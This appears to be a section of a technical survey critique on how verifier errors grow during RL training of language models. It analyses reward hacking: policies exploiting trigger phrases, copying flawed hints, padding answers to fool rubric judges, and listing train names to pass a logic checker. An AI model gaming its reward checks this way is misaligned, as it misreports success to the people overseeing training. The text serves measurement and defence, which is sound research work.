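The "python" error did no harm to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, because this model never wrote the word during training. To find out what makes a trigger harmful, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B with about 60 different three-token phrases as triggers, one per run. They had first measured two properties of each phrase in 10,240 responses from the untrained model. One was its frequency, the share of responses containing it. The other was its conditional advantage, which is calculated from the oracle reward:

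conditional advantage = average of (oracle reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation, over responses that contain the phrase

A phrase's conditional advantage is positive if the phrase tends to appear in better responses than average, and negative if it tends to appear in worse ones. For example, if a quarter of the responses to a question are correct, a phrase has a conditional advantage of +0.35 when 40% of the responses containing it are correct, and −0.35 when 10% are.

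| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The policy trained with "reason step by" learned to repeat the instructions in its prompt instead of answering. The policy trained with "let me verify" didn't adopt the phrase and did about as well as one trained with correct rewards.

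Gupta and Joshi summarise these results as a loss of accuracy that follows the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name both factors but don't multiply them, and the product fits these four examples poorly. The product is −0.008 for "let me verify" and −0.017 for "reason step by", so a doubling would have to explain a drop in accuracy from 89% to 2%. A better description is that a phrase associated with good responses spreads with them, even if it is fairly rare, and accuracy then stalls. A phrase associated with bad responses spreads only if it is common enough at the start, and accuracy then collapses.

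Each phrase tested appeared in 5–15% of the untrained model's responses, so even the "rare" ones were common. Lyu and colleagues looked for responses with no answer and found about one in 9,200. The runs that tested phrases can't show whether a policy would learn a trigger that rare.

### An illustrative model of a rare trigger

A simple model can show how an error that barely affects a static error rate could come to account for most of the rewards. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements.

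Suppose a policy writes one particular wrong response, the trigger, with probability s, and the verifier always accepts it. The rest of the time the policy makes a real attempt, which is correct with probability a, and the verifier judges these attempts perfectly. At the start, s is 0.001 and a is 0.5. The initial false positive rate is:

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5) = 0.2%

An audit of 500 responses would miss the trigger 61% of the time, since 0.999 to the 500th power is 0.61.

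The trigger always earns 1 and a real attempt earns a on average, so the trigger's reward advantage is 1 − a. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of the trigger, s ÷ (1 − s), by exp(0.1 × (1 − a)), which is about 1.05 here. The odds start at 1 to 999, so the number of updates until s reaches one half is:

ln(999) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 138

| Updates | Trigger probability (s) | Training reward | True accuracy | Exploitation rate |
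|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.501 | 50.0% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 1.2% | 0.506 | 49.4% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 12.9% | 0.565 | 43.5% | 22.9% |
| 138 | 49.8% | 0.749 | 25.1% | 66.5% |
| 200 | 95.7% | 0.978 | 2.2% | 97.8% |

Because a is 0.5, the false positive rate equals the exploitation rate in every row. It rises from 0.2% to 97.8% although the verifier never changes.

After 50 updates, the training reward has risen by only about half a point, which a developer would probably not notice. But a new audit of 500 responses at that stage would contain about six triggers on average, with only a 0.2% chance of containing none. An audit at the start of training would have needed about 6,000 responses to have the same chance of finding the trigger. Small audits repeated during training can therefore find a spreading error by checking fewer responses than one large audit beforehand.

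A more accurate policy has less to gain from the trigger, so exploitation takes longer. s reaches one half after 86 updates if a is 0.2, and after 691 if a is 0.9. Real policies also improve as they train. If a rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 over the first 100 updates and stays there, s reaches one half after about 490. Use of the trigger keeps growing as long as some real attempts fail.

If the verifier accepts the trigger only with probability f, the advantage becomes f − a, which is negative once the policy's accuracy exceeds f. This may explain why, in another of Egashira and colleagues' results, the policy did not exploit a verifier that accepted wrong "python" responses only half the time. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity uses the oracle reward, so it doesn't depend on how often the verifier accepts the trigger. A more likely reason is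 that real attempts earned more reward than "python" once the policy could solve over half the problems. When the verifier accepted 80% of wrong "python" responses, Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps, which fits this explanation.

The model's outcome depends on holding *a* fixed. Correct answers also earn a reward of 1, so if the policy could learn to write them as easily as the trigger, both would become more common at the same rate. Only about one accepted response in 500 would still be wrong. The trigger takes over because the same text works on every question, while the policy has to work out each correct answer separately.

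How quickly the trigger takes over depends on the update rule. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule of this form for updates with a KL penalty that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. In its equations for plain GRPO, the log-odds of a response change at a rate that is also proportional to s × (1 − s), so a rare response spreads very slowly at first. With the same step size and reward advantage, s would take about 20,000 updates to reach one half, with about 18,000 of them spent below 1%. The trigger still takes over, but the figure of 138 updates does not predict how long that would take in a real training run.

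### Wrong acceptances before and after 20 rounds

Moya and colleagues measured the exploitation rate in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following rules in the prompt. The verifier checks only the last two digits of the 12-digit answer. The prompt also contains a hint that ends in the right two digits but has at least one mistake before them. The verifier accepts a response that copies this hint, even though the answer is wrong.

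The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints, and answers that the verifier rejects. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses each. The next table gives results on test prompts for two mixtures, with those after training averaged over five runs.

| | Mixture 1: before | Mixture 1: after | Mixture 2: before | Mixture 2: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
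| Accepted responses | 69.5% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 98.8% |
| Correct responses | 30.5% | 2.2% | 31.2% | 0.5% |
| Exploitation rate | 56.2% | 97.8% | 61.2% | 99.5% |

The exploitation rate was high at the start because the researchers had taught the model to copy hints. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a known exploit can spread, but not how a policy discovers one.

Correct answers and copied hints both earned a reward of 1, so the rewards alone didn't favour copying. But with the first mixture, the number of wrong acceptances for every correct response rose from 1.3 to about 44. Copying, like the trigger in the illustrative model, works the same way on every prompt and is probably easier to learn than the replacement rules.

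Moya and colleagues also derive a condition for the exploitation rate to grow, which depends on the sum of two effects. The first is that wrong acceptances contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the rewards, so a high exploitation rate tends to rise further. The second depends on what the policy learns from correct responses. If the changes that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones also favour wrong acceptances over correct responses, the exploitation rate grows faster. It can fall if those changes favour correct responses over wrong acceptances.

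In simulations with a much simpler policy, correctness fell from the start when half the accepted responses were initially wrong. It rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and rose throughout when 10% were wrong. A small exploitation rate therefore does not always cause correctness to decline, at least within the period simulated.

Fairly few correct labels can prevent the collapse. When Moya and colleagues checked a quarter of the accepted responses and used the resulting labels, about 72 per run, to correct the updates, the model trained on the first mixture reached 95.2% correctness.

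Egashira and colleagues instead replaced the faulty verifier with the oracle at regular intervals. Using the oracle at every tenth step prevented most of the stalling, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. In most of these runs, the policy still wrote the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning.

### Random errors and the Youden index

If errors are random, the Youden index, J, determines which way training pushes the policy. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards:

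average advantage of correct responses − average advantage of wrong responses = J ÷ σ

Training therefore favours correct responses when J is positive and wrong ones when it is negative. According to the analysis, for any positive J the policy eventually reaches the accuracy it would have reached with a perfect verifier, though at J = 0.5 this should take roughly twice as long. Verifier errors would then affect only the speed of learning (the "rate" in the paper's title), not its outcome (the "fate").

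Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems while changing the test verdicts at random. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. Each result is the average of five runs.

| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
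| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicts the direction well. But every run stopped after 1,410 steps, when the policies trained with errors were still behind, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would have caught up. The analysis also predicts that with a KL penalty towards the starting model, the policy settles at an accuracy that depends on J, in which case more training wouldn't close the gap.

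At J = 0.3, false positives were more harmful than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their result on how fast errors disappear late in training, but that result predicts faster convergence when there are no false negatives, the opposite of what they found.

The standard deviation in the formula offers a better explanation. A policy that is right 13% of the time rarely earns a reward from a verifier that rejects 70% of correct responses and accepts no wrong ones, so the standard deviation is small and each reward has a large effect. J ÷ σ is about 1.6 for this verifier and 0.7 for the one with only false positives. In groups of eight, many of which contain no accepted response, the first verifier's calculated advantage over the second shrinks to about 25%. For a policy that is right 87% of the time, the order reverses. Which kind of random error does more harm therefore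 depends on how hard the questions are for the policy.

J doesn't provide the same assurance when the policy can trigger the error. In the illustrative model, J starts at 0.998 and is still 0.77 after 100 updates, even though accuracy falls the whole time. The false positive rate in J is an average over all wrong responses, but the verifier accepts every wrong response that contains the trigger and rejects all the others.

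### The dispute over imperfect verifiers

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to invert every test result for its group of responses. With correct rewards, the model scored 89.0%. Inverting up to 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than one point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about two. Inverting 40% lowered it substantially.

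The paper's title claims more than its results support. With 20% of the groups inverted, the 95% interval ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the validation set had only 90 problems.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in mathematics in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv's team flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips.

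Inverting a whole group of rewards is a mild error. It reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so at a rate of 20% the average update still points the right way with 60% of its normal strength. Errors in individual responses can be worse. Suppose all eight responses to a question are correct. Inverting the group changes every reward from 1 to 0, but the advantages are zero in either case. Flipping only one reward gives that response an advantage of −2.65, so training discourages a correct answer. If each reward has a 10% chance of flipping, such a group has a 57% chance of containing at least one flip. In Plesner and colleagues' runs with an error rate of 10%, the final score was 88.3% when they inverted whole groups, 86.3% when they inverted individual responses and 85.2% when they flipped individual test results.

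Other experiments with random errors had worse outcomes. Gupta and Joshi report that in Lv and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, even though J was 0.4. In a study by El Mansouri and colleagues, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, though an unusual training setup may explain part of the drop. A positive J therefore does not guarantee success, even when errors are random.

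Zhu and Kang (2026) argue the opposite in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They replaced reference answers with wrong ones written by a language model. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with correct references when 10% of the references were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were.

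Gupta and Joshi reconcile these results by noting that the studies planted different kinds of error. Random flips don't favour any particular wrong answer, and the correct answer still gets a higher average reward over many responses. A wrong reference makes the verifier reward the same wrong answer every time and never the correct one, so more training on that question can't average the error out. The false negative rate for the question is 100% and J is zero or negative, even if the average J over the dataset is high.

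Attempts to correct for known error rates support this explanation. Cai and colleagues planted random errors with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, and training with their corrections gave results close to those from correct rewards. The correction that uses only the false negative rate failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong references, even when it used the true error rates.

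The difference in kind doesn't explain why a dataset with only wrong references lowered accuracy by as little as 9.8 points. With J at or below zero on every question, accuracy should not have improved at all. It may have improved partly because some models do so under almost any reward, which can make a bad verifier look harmless. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones, while Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model may have been trained on the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems.

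Few real verifiers make strictly random errors. A rule-based checker always gives the same response the same verdict, so all its errors are systematic. Some systematic errors still behave much like random ones because the policy can't easily trigger them. When Egashira and colleagues accepted wrong responses whose length fell within a certain range, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and training only slowed down. The faulty unit tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also accepted wrong programs, but they did not do so more often during training.

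Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with language models that predicted the test results. Its best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0% when the tests were run. These are single runs, and the verifiers differ in both how often they err and the kinds of errors they make, so the scores don't separate the two effects. Separating them would require measuring each verifier's error rates and then training another policy with random errors at the same rates. If that policy did much better, the pattern of the verifier's errors would be responsible for the difference.

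## Error rates followed through training runs

Three studies from 2026 tracked the errors of real verifiers through training by having a more trusted judge check the same responses. The verifiers were unit tests, a language model that grades responses against written criteria, and a program that checks logical rules. The unit tests rewarded wrong programs at a steady rate throughout training, while the logic checker and a weak language-model grader gave wrong rewards more often as training went on.

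### Weak and strengthened unit tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks from the benchmark MBPP. Each task comes with about three tests, and MBPP+, an extended version of the benchmark, adds about a hundred more. In five runs, the policy earned rewards for passing the original tests, and in five others, for passing the added tests. Each run lasted 400 steps, with everything else the same.

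Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis and the criteria before seeing the results. The original tests would count as harmless if they lowered accuracy on 292 held-out tasks by less than 1.5 points and the share of wrong acceptances did not grow. Zhang used the added tests as the independent check.

The original tests rewarded 58.8% of responses, 8.4 points more than the added tests rewarded in the other group. About 8.8% of all responses passed the original tests but failed the added ones. These made up 15% of the rewarded responses overall, 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. On the held-out tasks, the policies trained with the original tests finished 0.20 points behind those trained with the added tests, with an upper limit of 0.75 on the gap.

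A static measurement would have predicted the 15% almost exactly. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training, and 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the added ones. (By Zhang's definition, the 15.3% is a share of the accepted programs, although Gupta and Joshi describe it as a share of the programs that fail the added tests.) The later errors were concentrated on tasks where these samples had revealed a weakness. On those tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the added tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

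Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the added tests and found that only 47.6% were wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits. By the audit's labels, about 7% of the rewarded programs were wrong, compared with 15% by the added tests. The audit didn't cover wrong programs that passed both sets of tests, so the true share could be higher.

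Training also improved the policies very little, which makes the small loss of accuracy less reassuring. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about two points overall. The margin of 1.5 points was therefore about three quarters of the gain, and the upper limit of 0.75 points was more than a third.

Zhang's published counts imply that each step used only 16 responses, eight for each of two tasks. A run of 400 steps would have used 6,400 responses and covered each task about three times. In the runs by Huang and colleagues, where a policy learned to write a bracket, one full step used 8,192 responses.

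Zhang also ran a preregistered 800-step follow-up on two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with three runs per model for each set of tests. Zhang tracked how often every accepted program in a group was wrong, and again found no growth. The runs had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 3.4 points over the 800 steps for the DeepSeek model, but only about a 37% chance of detecting a four-point rise for the Llama model.

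### A judge that credits written criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each question has a rubric with weighted criteria, such as mentioning a particular side effect. A judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

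Every 25 steps, the policies answered 300 test questions per subject, and three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the judge's verdicts. The researchers counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it. They then calculated:

share of new credit that is wrong = weight of newly credited criteria that all three models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

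A criterion is newly credited if the judge credits it at this checkpoint but didn't 25 steps earlier.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Mahmoud and colleagues call this an exploitation rate, but it leaves out criteria that the judge had already credited. Suppose the judge credits 100 equally weighted criteria, 80 of which it had already credited. If it is wrong about 10% of those 80 and 65% of the 20 new ones, only 21% of all the credits are wrong.

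Some new credits don't reflect learning. The policy writes a fresh response at each checkpoint, so a criterion can gain credit by chance and later lose it. As real progress slows, these fluctuations make up more of the new credits. This could raise the share of new credits that are wrong, even if the policy has not learned to exploit the judge.

Other measurements support the view that the policies got worse under the weak judge. The training reward kept rising while the reward from the three frontier models levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run using GPT-4o-mini with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters,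 the share of new credit that was wrong again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Each configuration had only one run.

It is less clear how many errors the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made. The researchers used macro F1 to compare the models' verdicts with expert labels on other responses. In medicine, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, the three frontier models scored 79.7 to 80.9, and the frontier models' unanimous verdict scored 80.5. The frontier models were therefore not clearly better than the strong judge at matching the experts, and they may have been wrong about some of the 15–21% of its new credits that they rejected. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, so its disagreements with the frontier models are more likely to be its own errors.

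In a static test on the untrained policy's medical responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three models on 82.9% of criteria, wrongly credited 10.3% and wrongly denied 6.8%. The paper calls the last two figures false positive and false negative rates, but they are shares of all criteria, since the three figures add up to 100%. If the untrained responses met 30% of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini would have credited 33.5%, and about 31% of those credits would have been wrong. The 39% at the first checkpoint is therefore not much higher than expected from the static test.

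Training seems to have produced more of the same errors rather than a new kind. GPT-5.4 wrote explanations for 53,447 wrong credits from the four main runs, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. The judge had accepted a partly met criterion in 36% of cases, inferred something the response didn't state in 35%, and accepted something merely related in 29%. These proportions barely changed during training. The medical responses became about four times as long under GPT-4o-mini, compared with 2.8 times under GPT-OSS-120B, and a longer response has more chances to mention something that resembles a criterion.

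Using three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the policy write responses with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those responses were under the same policy without the criteria. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write as it would with the criteria in its prompt. In the main medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the difference was smallest at step 250, when the frontier models' reward also peaked, but the training reward did not indicate that training should stop there.

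Even a judge that makes no errors can't make up for poor criteria. Judge models that saw the rubric preferred the final medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same judges didn't see the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts, partly because the trained policy's responses were longer and contained more factual mistakes.

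### A logic checker and a stricter version

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles about trains. The policy receives facts about each train's cars and labels showing which trains are eastbound. It has to write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The ordinary checker applies the rule to the same trains and accepts it if every label comes out right. A policy can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains instead of finding a rule.

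The stricter checker changes the names of the trains and cars before applying the rule, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of the old names doesn't. This test is exact for answers that depend on names, but it can't detect every poor rule. For example, a needlessly complicated rule about the cars could pass both checkers.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the ordinary checker and the other by the stricter one. In the first run, the rewards computed by the two checkers rose together until about step 250. The ordinary checker's reward then kept rising while the stricter checker's levelled off, and by the end they differed by about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

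If every response earned either 0 or 10, about 35% of all responses at the end of training passed only the ordinary checker, so at least 35% of the rewarded responses were wrong. Because an answer that passes after the renaming should also pass before it, wrong rejections can't offset wrong acceptances in this gap between the checkers, as they could in Huang and colleagues' comparison.

A static test could easily have missed the problem. When Helff and colleagues gave the finished Olmo-3 7B model 1,000 puzzles, none of its answers passed the ordinary checker and failed the stricter one. By the rule of three, the true share was probably below 0.3%. That model is closely related to the starting point of the training runs, but not identical to it.

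The researchers also found many such answers from some OpenAI models, but none from the models they classify as trained without RLVR. GPT-5-nano gave such answers on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles. They conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR, but two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR also gave none, and the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. The paired training runs are better evidence, although there was only one run with each checker.

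### Why some errors spread

| | Unit tests | Weak rubric judge | Logic checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main policy | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
| Independent judge | added tests, then an audit | three frontier models | the checker with names changed |
| Measure | rewarded programs that fail the added tests | new credit that all three models reject | gap between the two rewards |
| Early in training | 14.5% | 39% (medicine), 63% (science) | near zero |
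| End of training | 15.2% | 65% (medicine), 75% (science) | 3.5 out of 10 |
| Runs | 5 | 1 per subject | 1 |

The outcomes probably differ in part because some habits earn rewards on more tasks than others. Listing the eastbound trains works on every puzzle, and writing longer answers that touch on more topics probably helps on many rubrics, but a wrong program passes the tests of only one task. On the MBPP task with the largest persistent group of wrong acceptances, all 55 wrong programs in the audit were different, so training had no single text to reinforce.

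The wrong programs also had no advantage over correct ones, because GRPO gave both the same weight when they appeared in the same group. In only about 12% of the groups with an accepted program did all the accepted programs fail the added tests. Zhang found that untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and concluded that the tests selected existing errors and did not introduce new ones.

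The amount of training is another possible reason. Mahmoud and colleagues made five passes through 12,519 medical questions, with 16 responses to each question per pass. This gave about a million responses per run, over 150 times as many as in one of Zhang's 400-step runs. The policies in the MBPP experiment may not have been trained on enough responses to learn a behavior that worked across tasks.

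Two other code experiments suggest that weak tests can do more harm than Zhang found. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) trains one policy on 4,889 software tasks with their original tests and another on the same tasks with strengthened tests. The strengthened tests still had to accept the project's own fix, and every added check had to follow from the issue or from established public behaviour. The policy trained with the strengthened tests scored 59.1 at step 200, while the one trained with the original tests scored no more than 55.5 through step 350. The difference in tests probably caused this gap, but the scores don't show whether wrong acceptances became more common during training.

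*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that test accuracy dropped suddenly midway through training after its developers added problems with weak tests. That experiment changed the problems as well as the tests, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of the tests. Repeating Zhang's experiment with a larger model and several hundred thousand responses per run would show whether the error rate stayed steady only because there was so little training.

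The rubric experiment has the clearest comparison between verifiers because it changed only the judge and kept the policy and questions the same. It shows that the choice of judge matters, but it doesn't show which property of the judge is responsible. GPT-OSS-120B is more accurate than GPT-4o-mini, but its errors may also be harder for a policy to trigger.

### Verifiers facing stronger models

A verifier's error rate can also change because the policy's mistakes become harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions and then judge the answers of all 15 without seeing reference answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B had a false positive rate of 32% when judging answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% when judging those from Qwen3-32B.

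To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured these rates on problems that every model got wrong at least once. They suggest that weaker models often contradict themselves, while stronger ones carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent solution. A separate language-model judge did find fewer surface errors in the stronger models' solutions.

The researchers compared fixed models and trained none of them against the verifier, so this is not a training result. The models differ in size, training data and writing style as well as ability. A policy in training also receives rewards for the mistakes that the verifier accepts, which these models did not. The verifier's error rate could therefore change more or less during RLVR than it did across these models.

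It would probably be smaller for an answer verifier with a reference, which can compare the final answers and ignore most of the argument.

A judge's false positive rate can also rise while the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls. Suppose the weaker model is right 40% of the time, the stronger one is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from either. At the false positive rates Zhou and colleagues measured, 35% of the weaker model's accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 19% of the stronger model's. If a policy improved in the same way, its exploitation rate would fall even as the judge accepted a larger share of its wrong answers.

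### The claim that nobody has measured the growth

Gupta and Joshi cite Zhou and colleagues' result when they argue that static audits may understate how often a policy produces exploitable false positives. They add that researchers have not measured this directly in reinforcement learning. Later in the survey, they limit the claim to checkers that use a reference and call it a hypothesis.

The claim is too strong if taken literally, because Helff and colleagues measured wrong acceptances throughout a training run and saw them increase. Gupta and Joshi list that run in their table of errors by reference-based verifiers, along with the run in which Huang and colleagues' training reward diverged from the oracle reward near step 450. Gupta and Joshi also report that 94.26% of the outputs in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run became the phrase "Thought Process:", which is hard to explain unless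 wrong acceptances had increased.

The survey also describes a direct measurement from a training run whose reward needed no reference answers. The policy earned a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising.

Zhang also measured the error rate directly but found no growth. Static tests therefore do not always underestimate errors in training, at least for small models and short runs.

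None of these runs has human-labelled false positive and false negative rates for an ordinary answer verifier at both the start and the end of training. The gap reported by Huang and colleagues combines the two kinds of error and depends on GPT-4o's judgement. Human labelling of samples of both accepted and rejected responses at several checkpoints would provide these rates.

### A proposed reporting list

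Gupta and Joshi propose a list of what studies should report so that readers can compare them, and cite the studies that motivate each group of items. The table pairs the main items with results from their survey and from the studies described earlier.

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| The verifier's version, extraction settings and coverage | Two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on about half of the same rewritten answers, and a high score can hide crashes. |
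| Whether the judge grades criteria separately, and its output limit | The judging format can affect verdicts, and some reasoning judges return none when limited to a few tokens. |
| The grader used for the final evaluation | The same training method gets different scores in papers that use different graders. |
| False positive and false negative rates, or J, on the policy's own responses at the start and end | Training changes the responses that the verifier has to judge. |
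| Whether errors are random or systematic, with false positives and false negatives tested separately | Accepting every response with "python" ruined a policy that coped well with random errors. |
| Adversarial tests and the share of invalid responses | A verifier can do well on real attempts but accept a punctuation mark. |
| An oracle reward beside the training reward | The training reward can rise while correctness falls. |
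| The final and best checkpoints, and several runs | The best checkpoint can hide a later collapse, and only some runs may collapse. |
| The chance of solving a problem in several attempts as well as in one | Training on wrong references lowered the chance in several attempts below the untrained model's. |
| More than one model family, and results with random rewards | Random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on MATH-500 but did little for other families or harmed them. |
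| Benchmarks newer than the model, and a test for contamination | Given part of each MATH-500 problem, the same Qwen model could complete over half of them, but Llama-3.1-8B only 3.8%. |
| Results by problem and category | In one study, models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. |
| For majority-vote rewards, the accuracy of the rewards as well as the labels | At the start of one run, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. |
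| Checked references, and filtered training examples from other models | Two of six models began exploiting rewards within 100 steps after learning from examples of which only 1.2% contained exploits. |
| The verdicts and code | Other researchers can then judge the same responses again. |

The 37% and 92% figures differ because a wrong answer receives a wrong reward only if it matches the wrong majority. If the correct answer is 7 and the majority answer is 5, a response of 9 correctly receives a reward of 0.

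Gupta and Joshi also advise against treating entropy, which measures how varied a policy's outputs are, as a sign of healthy training. A policy that writes long random strings could have high entropy without solving anything. Low entropy can mean that a policy consistently answers correctly or that it consistently uses exploits.

Studies should report both of a verifier's error rates rather than only J, because J leaves out information that matters for training. Rad and colleagues trained policies with two verifiers that had the same J, and the policies were not equally accurate. Studies should also report the share of responses that were correct, so that readers can calculate how many of the rewards were wrong.

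Measurements at only the start and end of a run can't show when a problem began, so developers who want to stop in time need checks in between. In Helff and colleagues' run, a check at step 250 would have shown almost no gap between the two rewards, and one at step 500 would have shown a large gap. Studies should also report the number of responses per step, because 800 steps with 16 responses each involve far less training than 500 steps with thousands each.

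Gupta and Joshi ask for an oracle reward but not for the oracle's error rate, though they list guarding against exploitation of the oracle as an open problem. Zhang's audit is a good reason to ask for the error rate too. The added tests caught many wrong programs, but about half of the rewarded programs they rejected were not wrong.
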